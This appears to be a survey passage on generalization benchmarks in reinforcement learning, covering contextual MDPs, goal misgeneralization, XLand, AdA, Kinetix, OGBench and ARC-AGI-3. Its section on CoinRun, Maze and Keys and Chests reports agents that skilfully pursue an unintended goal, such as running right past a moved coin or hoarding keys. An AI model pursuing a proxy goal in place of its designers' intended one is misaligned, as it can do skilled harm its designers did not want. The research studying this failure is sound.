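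In the larger robot tests, a cheetah had to run at a given speed and an ant in a given direction. The context changed the goal while mass and friction stayed fixed, so these tests provide less evidence about varied physics. For cheetah speeds above 2.6, ordinary training on one context gave the best results. The method assumes smooth change, which is reasonable for friction or mass but less so for a motor that is either normal or reversed.

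### Shared hypernetworks for abrupt changes

Benad and colleagues designed their method, DMA*-SH, for abrupt changes of this kind. Its agent never observes the context and has to infer it from the effects of its recent actions.

When a motor is reversed, the agent must multiply the command for a normal motor by the context c. An ordinary network that receives c as an extra input computes a piecewise linear function. Such a network provably can't reproduce the product of two continuously varying inputs exactly, although it can come close with enough pieces. A hypernetwork, which outputs the weights of another network, can reproduce the product exactly by turning the context into a weight that the second network multiplies by the state.

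DMA*-SH works in four steps:

1. An encoder reads a short window of recent states, actions and changes of state, and summarizes it in eight numbers.
2. A hypernetwork turns this summary into the weights of a small add-on module, or adapter.
3. Copies of the adapter go into three networks: a model that predicts the next change of state, the policy, and the value function.
4. The prediction errors of the first network train the encoder and the hypernetwork. Rewards train the rest of the policy and the value function, but they cannot alter the adapter.

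Because the adapter is trained only on prediction errors, its output has to describe how the robot responds to commands, and the policy has to use that description.

The accompanying Actuator Inversion Benchmark includes tasks with reversed motors, tasks with two swapped control channels, and tasks where only ordinary parameters such as gravity vary. These are normalized scores, averaged over the training contexts and two sets of new ones:

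| Method | Access to the context | Overlapping contexts | Non-overlapping contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | None | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Amago, a recurrent agent | Through memory | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Context added to the input | Sees it | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Decision Adapter, with separate hypernetworks | Sees it | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DMA*-SH | Infers it | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Domain randomization without memory performs fairly well when contexts overlap and poorly when they don't, as the cart example suggests. Amago has no component designed for reversed motors, but its memory recovers most of the lost performance, although its network is also larger than the others. In contexts outside the training ranges, DMA*-SH scored 11.5% higher than the agent with the context added to its input.

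An agent that has to infer the context beats agents that know it, but the methods also use different networks, so the comparison doesn't suggest that hiding the context helps. When both methods use hypernetworks, the difference is smaller, and for overlapping contexts it is within the margin of error.

DMA*-SH achieved higher returns than simpler versions of the same method, even though the summary it inferred carried less information about the exact context. In one task with varying mass and a possibly reversed motor, the summaries for different masses largely merged, while those for the two motor directions stayed apart. Mass had little effect on the best policy in that task, but the agent had to account for the motor's direction.

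### Reusing a world model in another room

*Before We Adapt*, an October 2026 study of continual learning, found that a world model can fail in a new place even when the physics stays the same. It divides context into behavioural context, the rules for how the world responds to the agent, and physical context, which covers layout, geometry and location. Mass and friction would therefore count as behavioural context, even though they are physical parameters. The experiments changed only the physical context, the case in which a learned model should be easiest to reuse.

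The study trained two model-based agents, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, in one room of a Four Rooms grid and tested their predictions in the other rooms without further training. The measure was

G = log₁₀(prediction error in the new room / average prediction error in the training room)

so a value of 1 means that the error is ten times as large. It measures how well the model predicts the next step, not how much reward the agent would earn.

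The result depended strongly on what the agent observed. Errors rose in the new rooms when it received its coordinates and direction, and they rose most where the coordinates were furthest from those seen in training. Errors stayed much more stable when it received its distances to nearby obstacles, and were in between when it received both kinds of information. Moving one square forward has the same effect in every room, but a model trained only on coordinates from 1 to 8 may not predict that effect correctly at 15.

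Distances are a favourable choice for this test because they don't change when a room moves to another part of the grid. A camera image would mix such stable information with details specific to one room. TD-MPC's learned representation of the observations did not reliably filter out those details, though in principle it could have. Simple readouts fitted to its internal states in the training room did not always work in other rooms, and its representations of matching states could differ between rooms.

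## Why benchmarks rarely vary the goal or reward

Most of the benchmarks described so far keep the task the same, even when they vary the environment's layout, appearance or physics. For example, the walker always has to walk, and the maze agent always has to find the cheese.

Kirk and colleagues recorded what varies in 55 environments that researchers could use to test zero-shot generalization. Most of them vary more than one thing, so the counts for each type of variation add up to more than 55.

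| What varies between contexts | Environments | Share | Environments that vary only this |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 42 | 76% | 9 |
| Observation | 29 | 53% | 10 |
| Reward | 20 | 36% | 0 |
| Dynamics | 19 | 35% | 1 |

More than a third of the environments vary the reward, and slightly fewer vary the dynamics, but none varies only the reward. Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, also varies the starting state. When an agent fails on a new Meta-World task, researchers can't tell from its score whether the new goal or the new arrangement of objects caused the failure.

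This count leaves out environments released since the survey. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) sorts environments into similar groups but gives no totals. The newer benchmark in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also focuses on states and dynamics, on the grounds that agents with several objectives must already adapt to different rewards.

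One recent benchmark does isolate the reward. Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, simulate the heating, ventilation and air conditioning of thousands of buildings. In one of their settings, the building and its controls stay the same while the reward changes:

r = −(average squared distance from the target temperature) − w × (energy used / a baseline controller's energy use)

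The weight w is either 0 or 0.5, and the target temperature is constant, depends on whether people are in the building, or changes at random, which makes six tasks. But the paper's generalization experiments test agents on new buildings with the same kind of reward, so they don't measure how well a policy copes with a new kind of reward.

### What makes a goal harder to vary than a background

Kirk and colleagues point out that rearranging objects or changing how a simulator draws them is generally easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics, and that level generators can supply many layouts. Designers who vary the reward also have to decide how the agent will find out what it is supposed to do.

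Suppose a robot arm faces a half-open drawer. In one context it earns a reward for opening the drawer, and in the other for closing it. The camera image is the same in both, so the agent can't tell which way to move. A hidden goal can be harder to discover than hidden friction, because an agent can detect friction from how things move. The drawer slides the same way in both contexts, so the agent can learn the goal only from the rewards. If the only reward comes at the end of the task, the agent may have to complete the wrong task before it can tell which one is right.

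Some environments can vary the reward without describing the change to the agent. MDP Playground can vary all four properties, but Kirk and colleagues note that it has no way to describe a changed reward to the agent. In the building benchmark of Taboga and colleagues, the agent observes the target temperature in the tasks where it varies, but the listed observations don't include the energy weight. Two tasks that differ only in that weight therefore look the same to the agent, even though only one penalizes energy use.

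Changing the reward also makes scores harder to compare. If an agent is trained to open a drawer for 10 points and tested on closing it for 1, it has a generalization gap of 9 even if it does both perfectly. Dividing scores by a baseline helps, but the same reward formula can still favor different behavior in different environments. Taboga and colleagues found that high weights on energy use led agents in a small office to switch the temperature-control system off, while in a medium-sized office the average temperature error hardly changed. Some benchmarks avoid the problem of scale by reporting how often the agent reaches its goal instead of its return.

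### The principle of unchanged optimality

Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose a rule for designing benchmarks: a single policy should exist that is optimal in every training and test environment. In the notation used earlier, there should be a policy π* such that

R(π*, M(c)) = the highest return that any policy can achieve in M(c), for every c in C_train and C_test

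Supervised learning normally meets this condition automatically. A photograph has one correct label, so a classifier that labels every photograph correctly is also the best classifier for each one. Tasks with recoloured backgrounds also meet it, as long as the important objects stay visible, because the best action does not change.

Irpan and Song show that a benchmark can break the rule, using the example of MuJoCo robots that observe only their joint positions and velocities. If gravity changes between contexts, the best command for a given observation may change too, but a policy without memory has to respond to that observation in the same way. The drawer breaks the rule through the reward, because a policy that always opens it succeeds in one context and fails in the other.

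Such a benchmark still has a policy with the highest average return, and that policy may be a sensible compromise, like the cautious gait that some HalfCheetah agents learned under varied physics. But the compromise isn't optimal in every environment. Irpan and Song argue that the best policy for a limited training set then differs from the policy the designer wants, which makes the benchmark more like a test of memorization.

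A designer can restore the principle by showing the agent the context, such as an "open" or "close" signal in the drawer example, or by giving the policy a memory of the episode. If the reward function is hidden, that memory has to include the rewards received.

The principle guarantees only that a suitable policy exists. Irpan and Song stress that other policies may score just as well in training but fail in testing. This can easily happen when the goal never moves, as in CoinRun.

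### The moved coin

Because CoinRun's coin is always at the far right, an agent that runs right scores as well as one that looks for the coin. Testing on new levels from the same generator can't distinguish these agents, so CoinRun's level curves measure only how well agents get through unfamiliar levels.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, then tested them with the coin moved to a random reachable place. The reward was still 10 points for touching the coin, so in contextual MDP terms the test changed the starting state and not the reward. The agents got past obstacles as competently as before, but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

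In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to use them for a different goal. This differs from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes, because the coin may lie in its path. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports a similar experiment, in which an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 percentage points may come only from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. Without the baseline, a success rate of nearly 60% could have been mistaken for evidence that the agent partly understood the goal.

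The original 100,000 training levels varied in many ways, but the coin was always at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for the moved coin much more reliably, and randomizing more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the test.

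PPO trains a value function alongside the policy. In CoinRun, the policy had apparently learned to move right, while the value function had learned to assign high value to being next to the end wall. On 950 images from the game, the value function gave much higher estimates near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then let the character walk through the end wall. The estimated value was highest just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through.

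### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues also modified two other Procgen games, Maze and Heist, to test different ways a goal can be confused with something else.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent usually did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | A yellow diagonal line in a random place | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Went to the yellow gem |
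| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the maze with cheese, the researchers also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. As this region grew, agents did better when tested with the cheese in fully random positions, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving the coin in 2% of levels had a strong effect.

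In the maze with a line, the training and test objects both appeared in random places, so position couldn't help the agent. The agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It chose the colour in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. If a test level has ten keys and five chests, five of the keys are useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every one had been a good strategy.

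To separate skilled pursuit of the wrong goal from aimless failure, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = the sum over possible goals R of p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = the sum over fixed rules d of p(τ | d) × η(d)

Here η is the weight given to each goal or rule before seeing the path. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the test but p_agent is, on average, higher than p_device. The researchers tried this on paths they constructed in a small grid world. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.0674 for a path that mostly wandered at random. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. For the video games, they instead watched the agents and proposed a goal that would explain their behavior.

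### Did training ever specify the goal?

One can object that these agents did nothing wrong. During training, "get the coin" and "run right" earned the same reward, so the agent could not infer which one the designers meant. The yellow gem is an especially clear example, because nothing in training made the line's shape more important than its colour.

Langosco and colleagues largely accept this. They write that training in CoinRun and Maze leaves the link between states and rewards underspecified, which makes the failure unavoidable unless the algorithm's inductive biases match the intended goal. They say the gem result counts as misgeneralization only if the agent was supposed to collect lines. Their main point is that a correct reward function doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the intended goal. Designers may also need more varied training environments or an algorithm with different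 inductive biases.

They also distinguish this problem from a badly chosen reward, which can let an agent score well while behaving in an unintended way. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, scores badly on the same reward function it trained on. They argue that this problem matters for safety because an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that acts incompetently.

Underspecification doesn't fully explain the other results. When the cheese could appear in a region around the corner, going straight to the corner sometimes failed, but agents still relied on location. In Keys and Chests, collecting a key never earned a reward by itself. Training contained evidence against these shortcuts, but they probably worked well enough that the agents had little to gain by giving them up.

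### Ways of conveying a goal

In benchmarks with many goals, the agent may learn which goal applies from practice, a written instruction, the scene itself or an example of the desired result. Only some of these methods can work for a goal the agent hasn't trained on.

*Meta-World* (2019) introduced 50 robot-arm tasks because earlier tests of meta-learning were narrow. A common one treated different running speeds of the same simulated robot as different tasks. In meta-learning, the agent can learn a new task's goal by practising it. Kirk and colleagues think researchers could adapt Meta-World for zero-shot testing, but the agent would then need another way to learn the goal. Numbering the tasks would work for familiar ones, but a new task's number would give the agent no information about the goal, just as a maze's seed gives it none about the layout.

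Meta-World results can also be hard to interpret. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* notes that it is unclear how much tasks such as opening a door and opening a drawer have in common, and therefore how much an agent should be able to transfer between them. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta-World+* that many undocumented changes to the benchmark have prevented fair comparisons between algorithms. Their new version can reproduce past results and gives researchers more control over which tasks to include.

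BabyAI and RTFM are grid worlds that Kirk and colleagues classify as language-conditioned, meaning the agent's policy takes text as input. BabyAI varies the reward and the starting state, and RTFM varies both of these and the dynamics. Language is useful for describing unfamiliar goals because a new sentence can reuse familiar words. An agent that has learned to follow "open the red door" and "pick up the blue key" might also follow "open the blue door". XLand, a 3D environment that is also language-conditioned, varies all four properties.

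An agent can sometimes tell its task from the scene alone. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, assume that a single observation is enough. They regard running forwards and running backwards as variations of one task, and they wanted to test agents on tasks that were really different. They chose 11 tasks from RLBench, a collection of more than 100 robot-arm tasks. In each of five experiments, they trained an agent on ten of these and tested it on the one left out.

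Mandi and colleagues let their agents practise the new task, so the results measure adaptation rather than zero-shot generalization. Ordinary training on ten tasks, followed by further training on the new one, worked as well as the meta-learning method Reptile. It clearly beat learning from scratch and PEARL, which tries to infer the task from recent experience without changing its network's weights. Mandi and colleagues suspect that the training tasks looked so different from one another that PEARL never had to learn to infer a task from experience. Training is easier when the goal is obvious from the scene, but the agent may then be unprepared for a task it doesn't recognize.

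### Goals as target states

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) specifies each goal as a complete environment state for the agent to reach. The agent learns offline, using only recorded behaviour without rewards. Its policy π(a | s, g) takes the current state s and the goal g as input, and the agent aims to reach g in as few steps as possible. Because the policy receives g, a single policy can in theory be optimal for every goal, as the principle of unchanged optimality requires.

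A goal given as a complete state also includes details that don't matter. In a maze, the agent only has to reach the right position, but the goal specifies the pose of its body too. Park and colleagues therefore offer a version that gives only the relevant information, such as the position, so the agent doesn't have to work out which details matter.

Each task has five test pairs of a starting state and a goal, with small random changes. In Cube, the recorded data show a robot arm picking up random blocks and placing them in random places or on top of other blocks. The test goals require the arm to move, stack, swap or rearrange particular blocks. In Puzzle, the arm must produce a given pattern by pressing buttons that change their own colour and that of their neighbours. The largest puzzle has 24 buttons and about 16.8 million (2²⁴) possible patterns, so an agent can't practically learn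 each one separately.

The table shows the highest average success rate among the six methods in the original comparison, for agents that observed exact states instead of images.

| Task | Smallest version | Second | Third | Largest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, with 1, 2, 3 or 4 blocks | 68% | 40% | 4% | 0% |
| Puzzle, with 9, 16, 20 or 24 buttons | 95% | 26% | 14% | 12% |

With camera images, the best scores on Cube also fell, from 89% with one block to 14% with four. Part of the decline must come from the length of the tasks, since some goals in the largest puzzle take more than 20 button presses. The benchmark has no comparable score for goals that already appear in the recorded data, so these results don't provide a generalization gap for goals.

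Its mazes give a clearer comparison, because researchers can keep the maze the same and change only the training data. One dataset contains long journeys between random points, while another contains only short ones of at most four grid cells, which the agent must join together to reach distant goals. HIQL, a method that splits a journey into intermediate targets, steered a simulated four-legged robot through the medium maze with a success rate of 96% when trained on long journeys and 94% when trained on short ones. Switching from long to short journeys lowered its success rate from 91% to 67% in the large maze, and from 65% to 2% in the giant maze. The agent's ability to generalize to new goals depended heavily on how much of the route it had seen in one piece.

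Some OGBench results don't test this ability. Like earlier work, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses a version that fixes one goal for each task and adds rewards for that goal to the recorded data. That version's standard set has 50 such tasks, but a high average across them doesn't show that a single policy can pursue 50 different goals.

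## Open-ended and compositional task spaces

Some researchers build tasks from interchangeable parts, such as maps, objects, rules and goals. A few dozen parts can produce more tasks than any agent could train on, so researchers can easily make every test task new. A task space is open-ended if it can keep supplying tasks that pose different challenges, rather than variations of the same one. A new task can still closely resemble one from training, so the size of a task space does not guarantee a test of broad generalization.

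### How a few parts become many tasks

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a 3D world in which up to three players move around, carry objects and pursue goals. Each goal consists of predicates, statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "I am holding the purple sphere". Four relations (near, on, seeing and holding), nine objects, two players and five floor colours give 212 predicates.

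A goal can require up to three predicates at once, and it can require each of them to be either true or false:

| Predicates in the goal | Calculation | Possible goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 212 × 2 | 424 |
| 2 | (212 × 211 / 2) × 2² | 89,464 |
| 3 | (212 × 211 × 210 / 6) × 2³ | 12,524,960 |

Some of these goals are unachievable, such as making an unwilling opponent hold an object. A goal can also list up to three such combinations as alternatives, and each player has a separate goal. Stooke and colleagues calculate that about 200 predicates allow more than 10³⁷ two-player games. A map of 9 × 9 tiles can have more than 10¹⁶ layouts, and the number of tasks grows with the number of games multiplied by the number of layouts.

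These counts overstate how varied the tasks are. Replacing a purple sphere with a yellow one gives a new goal, but Stooke and colleagues expect colour to have a negligible effect on difficulty. Adding a fourth object colour would greatly increase the number of tasks without requiring any new skill.

Tasks can also be "unseen" in different ways. Suppose an agent has trained on the goals "hold the purple sphere" and "stand near the yellow cube". "Hold the yellow cube" combines familiar parts in a new way, which makes it a case of combinatorial interpolation. "Hold the green cone" contains a colour and a shape that the agent has never encountered. A task might instead introduce a new rule, such as cubes vanishing when lifted, so that the agent has to find another way to move them.

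Hill and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent*, studied new combinations in spoken-style commands. Their agent, a neural network with standard components, could carry out instructions it had never received, without further training. It had apparently learned how the meanings of words combine. They suggest that this ability may emerge when an agent learns in a rich environment rather than a simple, abstract one. They also stress that the agent was not completely systematic, so it could fail to carry out an instruction even when it knew every word.

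### XLand

An XLand task consists of a world, a game and the policies of the other players. The world sets the map and the starting positions, and the game gives each player a goal. The agent sees a first-person view and a symbolic description of its own goal, but not the rewards or the other players' goals. For example, its goal might be

(hold the purple sphere AND be near the yellow sphere) OR (see the opponent AND NOT be near the yellow sphere)

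If a true predicate counts as 1 and a false one as 0, the reward at each step is

r = the maximum over the alternatives of (the minimum over the predicates in that alternative)

The minimum over the predicates in an alternative is 1 only if all of them hold, and the maximum over alternatives is 1 if at least one is complete. An episode has 900 steps, or about two minutes of play, so the undiscounted return is at most 900. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is to stay out of the seeker's sight.

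A generator assembles each map from floor tiles and ramps, allowing only pieces that fit their neighbours. Most randomly chosen tasks would be too easy or too hard to teach the agent much, so before training on a task, the system runs both the agent and a random policy on it ten times. It accepts the task only if the agent rarely scores very high, the agent usually beats the random policy by some margin, and the random policy scores poorly.

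The thresholds for these tests also change. Stooke and colleagues trained several agents side by side, each with its own thresholds. When one agent clearly outperformed another, the weaker one received a copy of the stronger one's network and a slightly altered copy of its settings. They trained five generations like this, and each new generation began by learning from the best agent of the previous one. In an experiment on a later generation, removing the task filter lowered the score on difficult tasks by about 65%.

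#### Scoring by percentiles

An average over so many tasks can conceal complete failures. Stooke and colleagues first divide an agent's score on each game by the best score that a mixture of known agents can achieve. They then sort the results and compare percentiles. These invented scores on ten tasks show why:

| Agent | Normalized scores | Mean | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
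| A | 0 on four tasks, 1 on six | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 on all ten | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Agent A has the higher mean although it fails on four tasks. Under the XLand rule, one agent ranks above another only if it does at least as well at every percentile from 0 to 50 and better at one or more. Neither A nor B meets this condition, so neither ranks above the other.

The final XLand agent earned some reward in 95% of the generated test tasks, and the rest turned out to be impossible, mostly because they required control over an uncooperative opponent. However, a single rewarded step out of 900 counts as earning some reward, and a goal such as "do not see the opponent" may be true before the agent does anything. The agent's 10th percentile score was 82% and its median was 112%. A score above 100% means that it outperformed the reference agents, though it may still have played imperfectly.

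During training, the generator rejected every game that matched a test game, even with the colours swapped, and every world that matched a test world. It did not hold back any predicates, so the generated test measures how well the agent handles new combinations.

#### Tasks made by hand

Stooke and colleagues also designed 42 test tasks by hand, many of which the training generator would rarely or never produce. The agent's average return was 585 out of 900. In one task, it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that could not occur in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with its gadget and walked up. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have been throwing objects out of a general habit of moving things around when stuck, not because it was looking for a ramp.

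The agent failed completely on some other tasks. When a chasm separated it from its target, it fell in and stayed there, perhaps because the training worlds had no inescapable places. It also failed when it had to build several ramps or lure another player onto a particular floor.

On a selection of the hand-made tasks, the agent scored 39% of the maximum without practice and 77% after 100 million steps of further training on each task. An agent trained from scratch with the same amount of practice scored 9%. The earlier training was therefore a good foundation for learning these tasks, but only the 39% score measures zero-shot generalization.

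### The Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added production rules to XLand. A production rule replaces some objects with others when a condition becomes true. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might disappear when they come close together, leaving a purple cube. Each goal has only one predicate, but the agent may need to trigger several rules in the right order to create the object the goal requires. Some or all of a task's rules can be hidden from the agent.

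Their Adaptive Agent (AdA) can attempt the same task several times. Bauer and colleagues call each attempt a trial and the whole series an episode, whereas this report has so far used "episode" for a single attempt. The world resets between trials, but the agent keeps its memory, and its network weights stay fixed throughout. Only performance with a single trial measures zero-shot generalization, while improvement over later trials is a form of generalization after adaptation.

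In some tasks, this difference is unavoidable. In one, the agent has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from a pair of objects, and another destroys the ingredients. The agent can only guess at first, as with the cart whose motor may be reversed, but from the second trial onwards it can use its memory of the result. A low first-trial score may therefore reflect missing information rather than poor generalization.

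Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks, giving it 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 trials per task. They scored only the last trial and divided its reward by that of a version of the agent fine-tuned on the test tasks. With one trial, AdA matched an agent that had trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not weakened its zero-shot performance. With more trials, AdA improved on more than 80% of the tasks, and the gain from one trial to two was especially large.

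One hundred people and AdA played 30 hand-made tasks and improved at a similar pace over successive trials. People solved a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. AdA solved some tasks that people couldn't, probably because people found the controls difficult.

Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents trained on 200 million, particularly when the network was large. The smaller pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, and the larger one combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Each pool therefore had far fewer distinct worlds and games than tasks, which may explain why an agent could still overfit to 200 million tasks.

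### XLand-MiniGrid

DeepMind did not release XLand's code, and training AdA took about five weeks on 64 specialized processors. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) created XLand-MiniGrid, an open-source grid-world version of XLand that can run millions of steps per second on one graphics processor.

Its generator builds each task backwards from the goal:

1. It picks a goal, such as placing a red circle next to a green circle.
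2. It picks a rule that produces one of the required objects. For instance, a blue pyramid next to a purple square might become a red circle.
3. It may add further rules that produce the pyramid or the square.
4. It places the starting ingredients on the grid, along with distracting objects.
5. It adds rules that lead to dead ends, such as one that uses up the purple square when it touches a yellow circle.

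In the main experiments, the agent sees neither the rules nor the goal and has to discover them by trial and error. The library includes four benchmarks of increasing complexity, each with a million ready-made sets of rules and goals. It also includes larger versions of the two most complex benchmarks.

To test generalization, Nikulin and colleagues removed some goal types from the training tasks but kept all the rule types. They then tested the agent on 4,096 tasks with the removed goal types. A large gap between training and test scores remained on all the benchmarks, including the simplest, where the objects needed for the goal are already on the grid.

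The test score is the total from 25 trials, so it partly depends on what the agent learns by practising. A new type of hidden goal is also hard to discover. For example, an agent that has never earned a reward for placing one object directly above another has little reason to try it.

Another experiment showed the agent the rules and the goal. After training on 65,536 tasks, it could solve simple new tasks from the same benchmark, though not optimally. It scored close to zero on at least a fifth of the 1,024 test tasks, even though they came from the same generator as the training tasks. An agent that is told its goal may therefore still be unable to plan the steps.

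### Kinetix

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman et al., 2024) keeps the goal the same and varies the machine the agent controls. In every two-dimensional scene, a green shape has to touch a blue one without touching a red one. The agent operates all the motors and thrusters, which may belong to a car, a walking robot, a grasping arm or a random assembly of parts.

The generator starts with an empty scene and adds circles and polygons, some of them attached to existing shapes. Each scene has one green shape, one blue shape and at least one motor or thruster. The generator discards scenes that solve themselves when the agent does nothing, but it can't easily detect impossible ones. The training algorithm therefore estimates the agent's success rate p on many random scenes and favours those with high learnability:

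learnability = p(1 − p)

Learnability is 0.25 for a scene the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time, and 0 for one it always or never solves. An impossible scene always has a learnability of 0, so the algorithm leaves it out.

Matthews and colleagues trained agents for five billion steps and tested them on 74 hand-designed scenes, grouped by size. The agents solved most of the small scenes without having trained on them. They solved fewer of the medium ones, and on the large ones their progress was slow and uneven. Larger random scenes seem more likely to be impossible to solve, so less of the training data is useful.

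In the Car-Ramp scene, a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this scene for a billion steps never succeeded, because PPO did not get past the initial penalty for moving away. The general agent succeeded in about 5% of attempts without any practice on the scene, and a little further training made it reliable. Car-Ramp was one of only two scenes, out of 74, where general training succeeded and direct training failed.

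The agent observes the position, speed and physical properties of every part. Since this information is complete and the goal never changes, a single policy could be optimal in every scene, as the principle of unchanged optimality requires. Failures on the large scenes therefore can't come from a hidden goal or hidden physics.

### Language models and tasks that may not be new

In Procgen, researchers know which 200 levels the agent trained on. A language model first learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. Outside researchers usually can't inspect all of this text, so they don't know C_train. The text may contain a test puzzle, its solution, the same puzzle in other words, or the code that generates it. Searching for exact copies would find only some of these.

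A related problem arose with ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning benchmarks meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. The first two versions consist of fixed puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from examples. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) warns that even carefully made datasets of this kind can become vulnerable to overfitting as developers produce training data aimed at them. Keeping the test answers secret does not prevent this, because developers can imitate the style of the public puzzles.

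ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small interactive games. The games come without instructions, so the agent has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing (*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, 2026). An early preview had three public games for development and three private ones that decided the ranking. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that each game had eight to ten levels, each of which introduced new mechanics. The preview ranked agents by levels completed and used the total number of actions to break ties.

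*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) announced that the full benchmark would have hundreds of new environments and a score comparing how efficiently people and AI systems learn. An agent can apply what it learns on one level of a game to the next, so the total score, like scores on AdA's later trials, reflects adaptation as well as zero-shot performance.

When the foundation introduced ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it knew of no other general benchmark for agents on which AI scores were not already close to the maximum. Progress since then has depended partly on how developers run their models. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark about discovery in games, cites a July 2026 post by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders on how enabling two settings tripled OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 scores. A score in an unfamiliar game therefore measures the model together with the software and settings used to run it.

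Researchers can also generate tasks at test time. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators of problems in areas such as algebra, logic, geometry and common games. Each generator has an adjustable difficulty and a verifier, which is a program that checks the answer. In 2025, leading models performed poorly on the harder settings. Researchers can test extrapolation by raising the difficulty beyond the training range, which a fixed list of questions rarely allows.

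Fresh problems and private games solve different parts of the contamination problem. A model can't have memorized the answer to a problem generated after its training, provided the generator can produce enough different problems to avoid repeats. But the generators in REASONING GYM are public and also serve as training environments. A model that has practised on them is tested on new problems of a familiar kind, much as a Procgen agent is tested on new levels of a game it has already played.

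A private game can have rules that developers have not specifically trained for, but only while it stays private. Even then, it may resemble games in the model's training text. A model may have learned from that text that keys usually open doors. Using this knowledge is fair, since human players have it too, but it makes the game less new to the model than one might expect of a private game.

### Broad generalization or wide interpolation?

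The argument for vast task spaces is that an agent can't memorize a solution to every task. An XLand agent trained on 700,000 games, a tiny fraction of the 10³⁷ available, was shown playing Capture the Flag, which it had never played before. Succeeding at many unseen games requires skills that transfer between them, such as exploring a map and carrying objects.

A sceptic can reply that wide training surrounds almost every test task with similar training tasks. If an agent has learned to hold every object and to stand on every floor, most new goals call for a familiar skill or a short sequence of them. The design of the benchmarks supports this objection:

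| Test | New in the test | Familiar from training |
|---|---|---|
| XLand, generated tasks | Combinations of predicates, maps | Every predicate and map tile |
| AdA, generated tasks | Combinations of goals and rules, maps | The types of goal and rule |
| XLand-MiniGrid, missing goals | Types of goal | The types of rule |
| Kinetix, hand-made scenes | Arrangements of parts | The parts and the goal |
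| ARC-AGI-3, private games | Whole games | Unknown |

Matthews and colleagues state that their training generator could, in principle, produce any of their hand-made scenes. XLand's designers also wanted a smooth task space, in which a small change to a game changes its properties only slightly. This helps the agent learn, but it also makes what worked in a training game more likely to work in a similar test game.

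The failures also fit the objection. The XLand agent fell into a kind of chasm that its training worlds never contained, AdA could not use a tool in a way its tasks almost never required, and the XLand-MiniGrid agent did badly on types of goal missing from its training. The improvised ramp is a counterexample, but it is weak evidence because it is a single success with an ambiguous explanation.

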